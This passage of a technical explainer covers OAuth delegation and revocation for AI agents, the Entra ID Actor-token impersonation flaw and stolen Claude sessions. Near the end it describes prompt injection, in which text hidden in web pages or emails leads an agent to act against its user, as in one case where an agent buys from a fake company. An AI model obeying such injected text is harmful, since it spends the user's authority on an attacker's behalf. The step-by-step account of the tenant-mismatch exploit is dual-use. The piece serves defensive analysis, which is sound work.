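- It could leave the actor token out of its request. If the server allows this, the payment will appear to come from Ana.
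- It could lend its token to a subcontractor, which would never appear in the chain because no exchange took place. Sender-constrained tokens make lending harder, but the booking agent could still sign proofs for the subcontractor.
- If its company runs its own authorization server, that server could delete the planning agent from the history or add an agent that took no part.
- It could book a different flight from the one in the task message. Every name in the chain would still be correct.

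### The 2026 drafts on actor chains

McGuinness's draft aims to make chains consistent between companies. Each actor object must contain an issuer as well as a subject, because two companies may both have an agent called `booking-agent`. The object should also give the actor's type, for example `ai_agent`. The draft recommends that services check the pair of subject and current actor for sensitive access, so the payment service might let Ana spend €2,000 herself but only €300 through the booking agent. The operator of each deployment decides which pairs to allow. The format does not stop a dishonest server from writing a well-formed but false history.

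Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, go further. In their "declared" profiles, recipients still rely on the authorization server for the history. In the "verified" profiles, each actor also signs a step proof when it passes work on. For Ana's trip, a simplified version would be:

1. The authorization server creates an identifier for the whole workflow, and every later token keeps it.
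2. The planning agent signs a proof, P₁, that it acted towards the booking agent.
3. The server computes a commitment, C₁ = H(P₁), where H is a hash function, and includes it in the token.
4. The booking agent signs a proof, P₂, for its step towards the payment service. The server computes C₂ = H(C₁, P₂) and includes that in the new token.

Changing or removing P₁ would change C₂, so an auditor who has the proofs could detect it. A server would need a hotel agent's signature to add that agent to the history. These profiles also allow a service that can see the path to base its decision on it, which the RFC rules out.

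The signatures don't prove that the booking agent itself acted, because a thief who has its private key can sign a valid step proof. The proofs are also useless as evidence if nobody keeps them. Prasad and colleagues exclude the content of the request from their design, so a verified chain could still result in a booking for the wrong flight.

In *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (2026), a companion draft to McGuinness's profile, each authorization server signs a receipt for the actor it adds, which would help an investigator find the server responsible for a false entry. In another companion IETF draft, on actor proofs, the actors sign for their own steps.

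None of these proposals is a standard. All are by individuals, and the IETF's OAuth working group would have to adopt them before they could become its standards. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless someone replaces them. The first version of McGuinness's profile was set to expire on November 1, 2026, the June version of the actor-chain draft expires on December 17, and the draft on actor proofs expires on January 5, 2027.

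The OAuth working group has more proposals than it can read. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told a meeting on June 1 that 32 drafts on agents and delegation had appeared in six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation. Fletcher wanted a more capable way to represent agents than the `sub` and `act` claims. Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, one of the chairs, said the group would put documents it had already adopted first. Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 framework, doubted that OAuth had the right foundation and pointed to a newer protocol, AAuth, which then had three deployments.

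In May, the IETF circulated a draft charter that lists delegation to automated agents, including across organisations, as planned work. The draft sets target dates for three other documents but none for the delegation work.

### When the chain crosses companies

Until now, one authorization server has known both agents. McGuinness works through a case much like Ana's in which it doesn't. Say Ana is travelling for work and logs in through her employer's identity provider, while the booking company runs its own authorization server and a booking tool:

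1. Ana logs in, and the planning agent receives an identity token from her employer's identity provider.
2. The planning agent exchanges it there for a signed grant addressed to the booking company's authorization server.
3. The booking company's server checks the grant and issues an access token of its own.
4. The planning agent calls the booking tool with that token.
5. The booking tool exchanges the token for a transaction token, which is meant for calls inside the company's systems, and uses it to check for free seats.

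Ana remains the subject throughout. The current actor is the planning agent until step 5, when the booking tool takes over.

The grant in step 2 is an identity assertion grant. It works when the booking company's server already trusts the employer's identity provider for single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for both companies. The OAuth working group has adopted this design, and the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists a fourth revision dated May 21, 2026. The grant carries Ana's identity to the booking company, but according to McGuinness it leaves the rules for checking actors, and the resulting `act` claims, to later profiles.

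Identity chaining is a more general pattern for the same problem. South gives the example of a financial adviser agent that collects a user's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. Because no single identity provider can vouch for the user at all three, each organisation's server exchanges the incoming token for one of its own and carries forward the identities of the user and the client. If the organisations share no identity provider, South suggests that the agent present a signed credential containing its delegated authority.

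Each border adds another server that the next service has to trust. In step 5, the seat database relies on a token from the booking company and has no direct evidence from Ana's employer. McGuinness complains in *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens* that two companies can both follow the standards and still disagree about who delegated what once a token has crossed between them.

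It can also be hard to tell whether two identifiers refer to the same person. Ana may be `ana-5521` at her employer and customer 88213 at the booking company. McGuinness's draft requires servers to treat two identifiers as different parties unless a configured rule links them, even if the names are similar. ServiceNow's flaw came from matching users by email address alone.

Agent2Agent (A2A) doesn't fill these gaps. In South's account from October 2025, it outlines how agents should authenticate but leaves many questions open, especially how to restrict what the next agent may do. In Ana's case, A2A would help the booking agent establish that the planning agent is calling. The two companies would still have to decide for themselves:

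- which of Ana's permissions to pass on
- whether the booking agent may hire a third agent
- how to record the chain

This division of work may last. According to the June minutes, OAuth participants were in contact with the organisers of a proposed IETF session on A2A to make sure it didn't take on authentication and authorization.

### Entra ID: impersonation without the user

Many organisations use Entra ID to manage their employees' logins to Microsoft's products and others. Each organisation has its own separate part of the service, called a tenant. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* describes a flaw, CVE-2025-55241, that would have let an outsider act as any user in almost any tenant, including as a Global Admin, the role with full control.

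The flaw involved what Microsoft calls Actor tokens. They have little in common with the actor token in a token exchange, which only identifies the acting party. Microsoft's own services used them to impersonate users:

1. Exchange, Microsoft's email service, obtained an Actor token, which carried Microsoft's signature and lasted 24 hours.
2. Exchange wrote a second token containing the user's identifier and placed the Actor token inside it. Nobody signed this outer token.
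3. The receiving service checked the signature on the Actor token and treated the call as the user's.

With one Actor token, Exchange could act as anyone in the tenant at that service for a day, with no evidence that the user had asked for anything. Under token exchange, even impersonation requires a subject token for one user, and the authorization server decides the new token's subject.

Actor tokens also lacked the usual safeguards. No one could revoke them, and Entra ID didn't log their issuance. They also bypassed Conditional Access, the rules an organisation uses to control when and how its users may log in.

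This design should still have confined each Actor token to one tenant. But the Azure AD Graph API, an old interface for managing Entra ID, didn't check that the tenant in the unsigned outer token matched the one in the signed Actor token. When Mollema changed the tenant in a test, he expected a refusal. Instead he got an error that the user didn't exist, which meant the interface had accepted the token. The call returned data when he used a real user's identifier.

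An attacker would have needed only the tenant's identifier, which is public, and a user's internal number. Microsoft assigned those numbers in sequence, so Mollema estimates that guessing one would have taken minutes to hours. Reading numbers from guest accounts would have been even faster, because a tenant that invites an outside guest stores the guest's number from their home tenant. An attacker could have used that number to impersonate the guest in the home tenant, then repeated the process from there, with two calls per tenant. Mollema tested the individual steps only in tenants set up for the purpose.

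Reading data this way left no trace in the victim's logs. Changes usually left an entry that combined the administrator's identifier with Exchange's display name. Mollema used that mismatch to write a search that other organisations could run on their own logs.

Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) states that customers don't need to do anything and that nobody exploited the flaw. On September 18, the day after Mollema's article appeared, Microsoft changed its rating of the attack's complexity from high to low. The severity score is now 10, the maximum. Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's security response centre told The Stack that the company had found no evidence of abuse. Microsoft had to rely on its internal records, and customers can't check this finding because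 they never had logs of what anyone read.

Microsoft already knew the general design was risky. Six days before Mollema's report, *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (Kannan, 2025) described applications that could impersonate users without proof that a user was involved. More than 200 engineers had worked on the problem and dealt with over 1,000 such cases. Mollema objects that Microsoft hasn't disclosed how many services still use Actor tokens.

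An `act` claim alone wouldn't have prevented this. The interface already identified Exchange as the caller, which is why that name appeared in the logs. The impersonation worked because the caller could write in any user's identifier and nothing compared the tenants. A signed impersonation token for one user would have stopped Mollema just as well as a delegation token. The case is strong evidence for having the authorization server sign the user's identity, and weaker evidence for also recording the actor.

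### The case for delegation and its costs

South, who wants agents to stop impersonating users altogether, makes the better argument for recording the actor. Services often log an agent's call exactly as they log the user's own. If Ana disputes a payment, the payment service can't tell whether she made it, her agent made it by mistake, or a thief made it with the agent's token. With both identities in the token, the service can record who gave the authority and which agent used it. It can also apply stricter rules to the agent than to Ana.

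That would resolve only part of the dispute, because a thief who presents the booking agent's token will appear in the records as the booking agent.

Some agents can't use this form of delegation. An agent that operates a website through a browser, as Ana would, works inside her logged-in session and never requests its own token. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, would let such an agent sign its web requests. According to South, this lets the website identify the platform that runs the agent, but delegation would also require evidence of what Ana allowed.

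Other agents have several principals at once. South imagines a chief financial officer who adds an agent to a group chat. The agent acts with the officer's permissions, so it can answer a colleague's question with salary data the colleague isn't allowed to see. A token with one subject can't encode the rule "only what everyone in this chat may read", and South knew of no popular protocol that could.

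Where delegation does fit, it adds delay. Ana's trip needs one exchange for the handover and two for the services, if the planning agent obtains its handover token in the same way. At a tenth of a second each, the three exchanges would add 0.3 seconds, which is little compared with the time the models take. But if an agent divides a job among five others and each of those divides its part among five more, the handovers alone take 5 + 25 = 30 exchanges, and none of them can happen if the authorization server is down. Macaroons and Biscuits avoid these requests, but the server then no longer controls each step centrally.

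A recorded chain also shows the payment service which planning agent Ana uses, and it may show a company's customers which subcontractors the company hires. South warns that the records that make agents accountable can also be combined into a profile of the user. Prasad and colleagues let the authorization server disclose the full chain, a selected part of it, or only the current actor. Hiding the earlier actors protects privacy, but a service that sees only the current actor can't refuse a call because of someone earlier in the chain. South mentions zero-knowledge proofs as a possible solution, but considers fitting them into existing identity standards a significant challenge.

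Consent is another problem. South describes a marketing analyst who asks an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it earns the most clicks. The agent might make hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds, which is too many for anyone to review. South proposes that the analyst or an administrator set limits in advance, such as a maximum budget and a list of permitted campaigns, and that the system require a person's approval only for unusual or risky actions.

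Advance limits work less well for controlling which agents join the chain. When Ana approves "book my trip", the planning agent may not have found a booking agent yet. She would have to consent in advance to any booking agent it might choose, or approve its choice later, when she may never have heard of the company behind it.

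## Revocation: withdrawing authority after a theft

Suppose an intruder on the planning agent's server copies Ana's access token, the refresh token and the agent's client secret at 09:20. The operator notices something odd at 09:50. At 10:00 the access token expires, and the intruder uses the refresh token and client secret to get a new one. At 10:05 the operator decides to cut off the intruder's access.

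Revoking a credential makes it invalid before it expires. Operators take other steps after a theft, such as resetting a password or replacing a key, but each leaves some credentials working.

### What each measure leaves working

| Measure | What it stops | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for expiry | The token that expires | The refresh token; any token that someone obtained by exchange |
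| Revoking the access token | Calls to services that look tokens up | Calls to services that check only the signature; usually the refresh token |
| Revoking the refresh token | Renewal | Current access tokens, at services that check only the signature |
| Replacing the client secret | Renewal and exchange with the old secret | Current access tokens; any second secret registered for the same agent |
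| Rotating the signing key | Nothing, until services stop accepting the old key | Every unexpired token signed with the old key |
| Resetting Ana's password | Logins with the old password | Usually all of the agent's tokens |
| Removing the agent's registration | New tokens for that agent | Current access tokens; API keys; tokens that other agents obtained from the agent's |

Revoking a stolen signing key takes more than a planned key rotation. In a planned rotation, the authorization server starts signing with a new key while services continue to accept the old one, so that tokens in use don't fail. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend this overlap. After a theft, the server also has to remove the old key from its published list of public keys, and every service has to discard its saved copy. Microsoft had stopped signing with the key that Storm-0558 used, but its services still accepted tokens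 signed with it. Withdrawing a key also invalidates the tokens it signed for honest agents, so those agents all need new ones at once.

A password reset does little here because OAuth was designed to keep the agent's access separate from Ana's password. When a user changes her Google password, however, Google cancels refresh tokens that include Gmail access, but not other refresh tokens.

The calendar service may keep accepting the intruder's token after the agent's registration is deleted. If the service checks only signatures and not the register, it will accept the intruder's 10:00 token until it expires at 11:00. Disabling the registration has the same effect as deleting it, but keeps the record for investigators, who may need to match the agent's identifier to old log entries.

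### Stolen Claude sessions, 2026

Anthropic had to deal with several of these credentials at once when criminals used infostealers to copy Claude users' login sessions. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) quotes the email that Anthropic sent to affected users. The thieves were using up the victims' paid allowance, and could also have triggered further purchases where a user had turned on automatic top-ups.

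Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded the unauthorised charges it identified. According to the notice, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, signing a user out "cancels that session everywhere, so the stolen copy stops working". A service can do this when it checks each session against a central record, as with a token lookup.

The sign-out did not remove the malware. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning* quotes Anthropic telling users that malware still on the computer could steal the next session in the same way. Malwarebytes advises users to clean the computer before they log in again or change any passwords, because otherwise the malware can copy the new credentials.

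Many users have also connected Claude to other accounts. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains how Claude can search and send a user's email, manage her calendar and save files. Google grants that access to Anthropic, so the thief wouldn't hold the Google token, but anyone with a working Claude session might be able to use the connection through Claude. Ending the session stops that access but leaves Google's grant in place, so if the malware captures Ana's next session, the thief regains the connection without needing Google's approval. Revoking the grant at Google would protect her mail, but the thief would still have her Claude account.

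Employers can act on only part of this. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner must enable the Google connectors before employees can use them. A personal account has no such owner, and if an employee has connected work email to a personal Claude account, the employer can't sign a thief out of that account.

An organisation that uses Google Workspace can cut off an outside app itself, because Google lets administrators control how apps use OAuth to reach the organisation's data. 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* notes that revoking an app's tokens only removes its access temporarily, since the user can grant it again. To keep the app out, the administrator has to block it in a separate setting. In late November 2026 Google announced further controls on AI assistants' access to Gmail, and The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports complaints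 from customers and developers that these could make agents harder to build.

A newer technique, device-bound session credentials, would make copied sessions much less useful. The browser proves that it holds a private key stored in the user's device, so the session doesn't work elsewhere. Okta notes that Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, can support the technique, but each website has to add support too.

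### Cancelling a token at the authorization server

RFC 7009, which the IETF published in 2013, defines a standard way for a client to cancel its own tokens. The planning agent would send:

```
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Authorization: Basic PLANNING-AGENT-ID-AND-SECRET

token=ANAS-REFRESH-TOKEN
&token_type_hint=refresh_token
```

To revoke a token, the server authenticates the agent, confirms that it issued the token to that agent, and cancels the token. If the token is a refresh token and the server can cancel access tokens, it should also cancel those from the same grant. When a client cancels only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token active, and an intruder who has it can use it to get another access token. The operator should therefore cancel the refresh token first.

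The standard works well when an agent revokes tokens it no longer needs, for example after Ana disconnects it. It is harder to use after a theft because the revocation request must include the token. The operator has a copy of the stolen refresh token, but not of the new tokens the intruder obtained with it. Only the authorization server's records can link those tokens to the theft, so the operator may have to ask the server's administrator to cancel everything issued under Ana's grant.

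In December 2025, Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggested that providers consider two IETF proposals that were still drafts. One, for global revocation, would let a security system request that an authorization server cancel everything it has issued for a given user. The other, Token Status List, lets resource servers check whether a token has been canceled. Each token contains a position in a string of bits, and the authorization server changes the bit at that position when it cancels the token. The calendar service downloads the list every few minutes and checks the bit for each token it receives. With one bit per token, a list for a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression.

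Using a status list takes fewer resources than looking up every token (introspection), but the calendar service can't detect a cancellation until it next downloads the list.

### Replacing the refresh token each time

In refresh-token rotation, the authorization server issues a new refresh token at every renewal and cancels the old one. If someone presents a cancelled token, two parties must have had a copy. The server can't identify the thief, so it cancels the whole series, and Ana has to connect the agent again.

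Suppose the planning agent and the intruder both hold refresh token R₁ at 09:20:

1. At 09:30 the intruder uses R₁ and receives a new access token and R₂.
2. At 10:00 the planning agent's access token expires, and the agent tries to use R₁.
3. The server recognises R₁ as used. It refuses the agent and cancels R₂.
4. The intruder can't renew again, but the 09:30 access token works until 10:30 wherever services check only signatures.

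If the agent had renewed first, the alarm would have come when the intruder tried R₁. Either way, the alarm is triggered only after both have tried to renew with R₁. If Ana's agent is idle from Friday to Monday, an intruder who renews first can keep renewing all weekend without triggering the alarm. An intruder who still controls the server can avoid the alarm by copying each new refresh token as it arrives and using the agent's access tokens without renewing separately.

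Rotation also produces false alarms. If the server's reply is lost on the network, the agent never receives R₂ and tries R₁ again, which looks like theft. Two instances of an agent that share a refresh token can cause the same problem. To avoid this, some providers accept the old token for a few more seconds, but a thief can also use it during that time.

The IETF's 2025 security advice for OAuth requires public clients either to rotate refresh tokens or to tie them to a private key. It doesn't require rotation for confidential clients such as Ana's planning agent, but in this case the intruder also has the client secret.

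### Sending a warning to other services

Ana's identity provider might learn of the theft first, while the calendar service belongs to another company. The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, gives them a common way to exchange warnings:

1. The calendar service asks to receive events about the users it shares with the identity provider.
2. When the provider learns of a theft, it writes a signed message that identifies Ana and the type of event, such as a revoked session.
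3. It sends the message to the calendar service, or holds it for the service to collect.
4. The calendar service verifies the signature and decides what to do. It might end the session, ask for a fresh login or ignore the warning.

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines the event types for this purpose, including revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer meet a company's security rules. Most concern people and their devices rather than agents. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that the value of such a system depends on which signals the parties send and how timely and accurate those signals are.

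Microsoft's continuous access evaluation applies the same idea to its own services. When an administrator disables an account, resets its password or revokes its refresh tokens, Entra ID notifies participating services such as Exchange Online. According to Microsoft's documentation, this can take up to 15 minutes, while rules about network location take effect immediately. The notified service refuses the access token and sends the client back to Entra ID, which checks its policies again before issuing another.

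Microsoft lets access tokens for these services last up to 28 hours because the services can receive revocation notices. The longer lifetime reduces the number of renewals, but if a notice fails to arrive, a stolen token could work for more than a day.

### How long the thief keeps access

The exposure window runs from the theft until no service accepts the stolen credential or anything derived from it. For one credential that the thief can keep renewing until the revocation, the window is:

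exposure window = detection delay + decision delay + min(remaining token life, signal propagation time)

The first two terms cover the time from the theft to the revocation. After that, the thief can't renew the current access token, which stops working when it expires or when the service detects the revocation, whichever comes first. If the service only checks signatures, the token works until it expires.

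In Ana's case, detection took 30 minutes and the decision another 15. The intruder's token had 55 minutes left at 10:05. If the calendar service checks only signatures, the window is 30 + 15 + 55 = 100 minutes. If a warning reaches the service in 15 minutes, the window is 30 + 15 + 15 = 60 minutes.

A thief who had copied only the 9:00 access token would have lost access at 10:00, after 40 minutes and before the operator decided anything. The formula would give too high a figure here because the token expired before anyone revoked it.

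| Arrangement | Exposure window |
|---|---|
| One-hour tokens, signature checks only | 100 minutes |
| One-hour tokens, warning arrives in 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Five-minute tokens, signature checks only | At most 50 minutes |
| Lookup on every call | 45 minutes |
| One-hour tokens, signature checks only, but detection in 5 minutes | 40 minutes |

In the last row, the operator revokes the refresh token at 09:40, before the intruder has used it to renew access, so the intruder's access ends when the 09:00 token expires. Faster detection helps more here than any of the changes to how services check tokens.

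The first two terms look even more important in real thefts. Nobody revoked the Drift tokens until 12 days (288 hours) after their first known misuse. Cutting the last term from an hour to zero would have shortened that time by about a third of one percent.

Once someone has detected a theft, the last term deserves more attention, because an agent can do a lot in a few minutes. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest budgeting for the number of operations an agent could perform on stale authority. They estimate this by adding the lifetime of the token or saved state to the propagation delay, then multiplying by the rate of operations. At two operations a second, a five-minute lifetime and a one-minute delay would allow 2 × 360 = 720 operations. Unlike the formula above, this one adds the two delays, which is the cautious choice when a service may keep using a saved answer after the warning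 reaches its company.

### NIST's recommended lifetimes

In NIST IR 8587, a December 2025 draft of US government guidance on tokens, Galluzzo and Regenscheid limit both access and identity tokens to one hour and recommend shorter lifetimes where the risk is higher. They want customers to be able to change the lifetime. Providers may also adjust it if they have other protections, such as revocation, detection of compromised tokens or proof that the presenter holds a private key.

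For signing keys, the recommended maximum depends on how many customers a stolen key would expose:

| Setting | Maximum time in use |
|---|---|
| A cloud provider's key shared by several customers | 30 days |
| A cloud provider's key for one customer | 3 months |
| A key for an organisation's own system on its own premises | 1 year |

The draft specifically asked reviewers for comments on both sets of limits.

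The draft is less convincing on revocation. It requires identity providers to ensure that cancelling an identity token reaches every connected system, but then concedes that cutting off all of a user's access tokens may be "extremely complicated if not technically impossible" when services check tokens themselves. It suggests combining short-lived access tokens with refresh tokens, so that the provider can at least refuse the next renewal.

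The draft ties the lifetime of a person's refresh token to how often that person must log in again. An agent that works alone has no repeat login, so for its refresh tokens the draft recommends adding ways to detect compromised tokens and register the devices that may use them, along with revocation and proof of a private key where possible.

Long-lived credentials are still common. Most JWTs in the collection of stolen data that Okta examined had lifetimes of a few minutes to an hour, but some JWTs last for months or years. Okta counted 1,843 login tokens, including encrypted ones, that had not expired when the collection appeared. Many credentials in the collection had remained valid for months after the malware copied them.

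### Tokens that outlive their source

The exposure window gets longer when the intruder can exchange the stolen token for others, because revoking the original may not revoke them. Jones and colleagues let implementers decide whether revoking a token also revokes the tokens issued in exchange for it.

Suppose every token lasts for a time *L*, and the operator revokes a token just after the server has issued it. In the worst case, the intruder exchanges it just before it expires and gets a new token that lasts for another *L*. Each further exchange adds the same again. After *m* exchanges, the last token expires at most

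(*m* + 1) × *L*

after the revocation. With one-hour tokens and two exchanges, that is 3 × 60 = 180 minutes.

Requiring each new token to expire no later than the token it came from prevents this, because no token can then outlast the first, however many exchanges there are. The limit is *L*, or 60 minutes.

| Token | Exchanged at | Expires without the rule | Expires with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
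| The revoked token, issued at 10:00 | n/a | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| First exchange | Just before 11:00 | Just before 12:00 | 11:00 |
| Second exchange | Just before 12:00 | Just before 13:00 | Impossible, because its source has expired |

The 180-minute figure also holds only if each server accepts the exchange after the revocation. A server that checks its own record of cancelled tokens would refuse the first exchange. The danger is greater when the chain crosses companies, because the booking company's server may check only the signature on a token from Ana's employer and never receive notice that the employer has revoked it. Without the rule or a limit on the number of exchanges, the intruder could continue indefinitely.

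Refresh tokens can break the rule. Jones and colleagues say that a server normally won't issue one in an exchange, but may do so when the client needs access after the original credential is no longer valid. An intruder who obtains one can keep getting new access tokens after the original credential expires. To keep the 60-minute limit, the server has to apply the same expiry time to the refresh token and every token obtained with it.

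The rule makes long chains harder to run. If the booking agent makes its exchange at 09:50 with a token that expires at 10:00, it has ten minutes to finish, and any agent it hires has less. An authorization server could instead record which token each new one came from and cancel the whole family. The workflow identifier in the draft by Prasad and colleagues would make the family easier to find. Other companies' servers would still have to receive notice of the cancellation and enforce it.

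### When an agent has authority from two sources

Cancelling everything that came from a revoked delegation can also go too far. Suppose Ana's employer authorises both the planning agent and a travel-desk agent to pay for her work trip with the company card. The planning agent passes this permission to the booking agent at 09:05, and the booking agent passes it to a seat agent at 09:10. At 09:20 the travel-desk agent gives the booking agent the same permission. The employer then discovers the intruder on the planning agent's server and has the 09:05 delegation withdrawn.

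*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Patricia Griffiths and Bradford Wade, 1976) describes a way to revoke delegated access in an IBM research database. A user could grant others access to a table and let them grant it onward. Revoking a grant was meant to leave permissions as if that grant had never existed.

The database applied this recursively, using the time of each grant:

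1. Delete the withdrawn grant.
2. Find the earliest remaining grant that allows its recipient to pass the permission on.
3. Withdraw every onward grant that the recipient made before that time, or all of them if no such grant remains.
4. Repeat the process for everyone who has just lost a grant.

In Ana's case, the booking agent keeps its permission because of the travel-desk agent's 09:20 delegation. The seat agent loses its permission because, without the planning agent's delegation, the booking agent would have had nothing to pass on at 09:10. If the booking agent had hired the seat agent at 09:25 instead, the seat agent would have kept its permission.

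VERA applies a simpler rule to networks of agents. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one chain of valid delegations connects it to a trusted starting point, here the employer. If *G* is the whole network, reach(*G*) is the set of agents with such a chain, and *e* is the withdrawn delegation, then the agents that lose authority are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

The backslash means "except for those in". Under this rule both the booking agent and the seat agent keep their authority, because a chain still runs from the employer through the travel-desk agent to each of them. The time of each delegation makes no difference.

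The older rule seems safer after a theft. The intruder controlled the planning agent when the booking agent hired the seat agent, and may have caused the hiring. The 09:10 delegation was possible only because of the compromised agent's authority, and if it is withdrawn, an honest seat agent can quickly get a new one. But the rule would be harder to apply to Ana's chain, because several companies would have to agree on the order of events, whereas Griffiths and Wade had one database with one clock.

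Both rules also depend on the employer having withdrawn the right delegation. If the intruder had taken over the booking agent instead, withdrawing only the planning agent's delegation would leave the intruder with the travel-desk agent's delegation. Liu and colleagues accept that the appropriate response to a stolen key is to cancel all of the agent's authority.

### Testing VERA

Liu and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones. The first cancels the recipient of the withdrawn delegation and every agent below it. The second does the same but stops at the boundary of one company's records. They ran 25 workflow scenarios in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and repeated each 20 times. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals:

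| Rule | Exactly right | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | None |
| Cancel everything below | 35.7% | Cut off all 320 shared agents that still had another valid delegation |
| Cancel everything below, within one company | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed into another company |

VERA's perfect score was guaranteed because its rule also defines the right answer. The useful result is how often the simpler rules fail, but this is based on only about 98 different withdrawals, all in workflows that the researchers set up. The total of 1,960 withdrawals counts 20 runs of each scenario, which were identical by design.

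They also extracted 47 workflow graphs from the code of 28 open-source LangGraph applications. In 31 of the graphs, at least one component received work from more than one other component. That suggests shared agents are common, although a connection in the code isn't necessarily a delegation of authority.

Another error can occur when several delegations are withdrawn at once. If the employer withdraws the booking agent's delegations from both the planning agent and the travel-desk agent, the booking agent should lose its authority. But if the system considers each withdrawal separately, the other delegation still supports the booking agent each time, so the agent keeps its authority. In tests on random networks, combining the separate results missed at least one agent that should have lost authority in about 21% of cases. A company responding to an intrusion is likely to withdraw several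 delegations together, so the system has to remove them all from the network before it determines which agents still have authority.

The payment service can check VERA's answer without contacting a central authority. The delegating company signs each delegation and withdrawal, and the receiving company signs a full list of the delegations its agent has accepted. Without that list, a dishonest company could hide the travel-desk agent's delegation and make the booking agent look as if it had no authority left. The replay included 260 attempts to hide a delegation this way, and the verifier rejected all of them.

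In a network of 2,000 agents, calculating which ones lose authority took about 2 milliseconds, and verifying the signed proof took 464 milliseconds. A service does this once per withdrawal, not on every call.

VERA doesn't deliver the withdrawals. Its answer is correct for the delegations and withdrawals that the payment service has seen, so if a withdrawal is delayed, the service keeps accepting an agent that should have lost its authority. VERA also doesn't handle permissions that require two approvals. If a payment needs approval from both the planning agent and the travel-desk agent, withdrawing either delegation should stop it.

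### Long tasks and outages

Short lifetimes limit the damage when a warning doesn't arrive, but they make agents depend more on the authorization server. An agent that works for eight hours needs eight one-hour tokens or 96 five-minute ones, and each renewal could fail while Ana is asleep and can't log in again.

Suppose the authorization server is down for 30 minutes and agents' tokens expire at evenly spread times. All the agents lose access during the outage if tokens last five minutes, half do if tokens last an hour, and about 2% do if tokens last 24 hours.

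Agents can avoid part of this problem by renewing early. If an agent renews its one-hour token every 30 minutes, it always has at least 30 minutes left when an outage begins. Renewing a five-minute token halfway through its lifetime leaves at least two and a half minutes. Early renewal doesn't extend the thief's access after a revocation beyond the token's normal lifetime.

If the calendar service looks up every token with the authorization server, an outage of that server forces it to either refuse every agent or accept tokens it hasn't checked. If it accepts them, an intruder who can overload the authorization server can keep using a revoked token. A service could reasonably accept unchecked tokens for reading a calendar and refuse them for payments.

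An hour seems a sensible default token lifetime for ordinary work, provided that the agent renews early and the authorization server can refuse the next renewal. Payments justify much shorter-lived or single-use tokens, because the agent needs them only briefly. Microsoft's 28-hour tokens make sense only where the services that accept them reliably receive and act on warnings.

Even prompt revocation may come too late for work already under way. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed the plan, and that saved data can remain available after an agent loses access to the source. If the intruder schedules a payment at 10:04 for 10:30, revoking the token at 10:05 won't stop it unless the payment service checks the authority again before it pays. Revoking an honest agent's token mid-task can also leave the work half done. For example, the booking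 agent may have paid for Ana's flight but not yet added it to her calendar. If the payment service's reply was lost, an agent that starts again with a new token could pay twice.

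## Forged requests: whether a model can tell who is really asking

Until someone revokes a stolen credential, requests sent with it pass every check on the token. If the receiver is an agent, its language model also reads the request and might notice that something is wrong. Suppose an intruder uses the planning agent's credentials to ask the booking agent for a flight Ana never wanted. The booking agent's model could refuse, but only if it can tell that the request isn't Ana's.

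### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a similar failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, where it recorded usage. A user who had no permission to write to the billing file could make the compiler overwrite it by naming it as the debugging file.

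A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks it. *25 Confused Deputy*, a set of course notes from the University of Texas, gives the example of a compiler that wrote to a billing file for a user. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to the file. The notes trace the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the administrator who installed it. One remedy is for the user to give the compiler an open file instead of a file name, so that the compiler writes with the user's authority and not its own. A booking agent that pays only with the macaroon it received with the task follows the same principle.

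Prompt injection turns a language model into a confused deputy. An attacker writes text that leads the model to follow instructions its user or developer never intended. The attacker can type the text to the agent (direct injection) or hide it in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email (indirect injection). *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system whose designers treat privilege escalation between agents as a confused-deputy problem. The compiler in Hardy's original confused-deputy example was easier to repair because the file name had a fixed place in the command, whereas any sentence an agent reads might change what it does.

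### Authentic and authorised requests

A request is authentic if it comes from the sender it names, and authorised if the principal wants it carried out. A forged request is not authentic, because the principal it names did not make it. Passing technical checks on a credential is evidence that a request is authentic, but after a theft, forged requests made with the stolen credential also pass.

| Request to the booking agent | From the named sender? | Passes the technical checks? | Does Ana want it? |
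|---|---|---|---|
| The planning agent asks for the 9:40 to Lisbon, as Ana wished | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder with the planning agent's token and private key asks for another flight | No | Yes | No |
| The planning agent, misled by a web page, asks for a ticket from a fake travel company | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ana writes from a friend's phone to ask for an aisle seat | Yes | No | Yes |

The intruder's request and the misled planning agent's request both look much like the genuine one to the booking agent. Strict checks also reject some genuine requests, as the aisle seat example shows.

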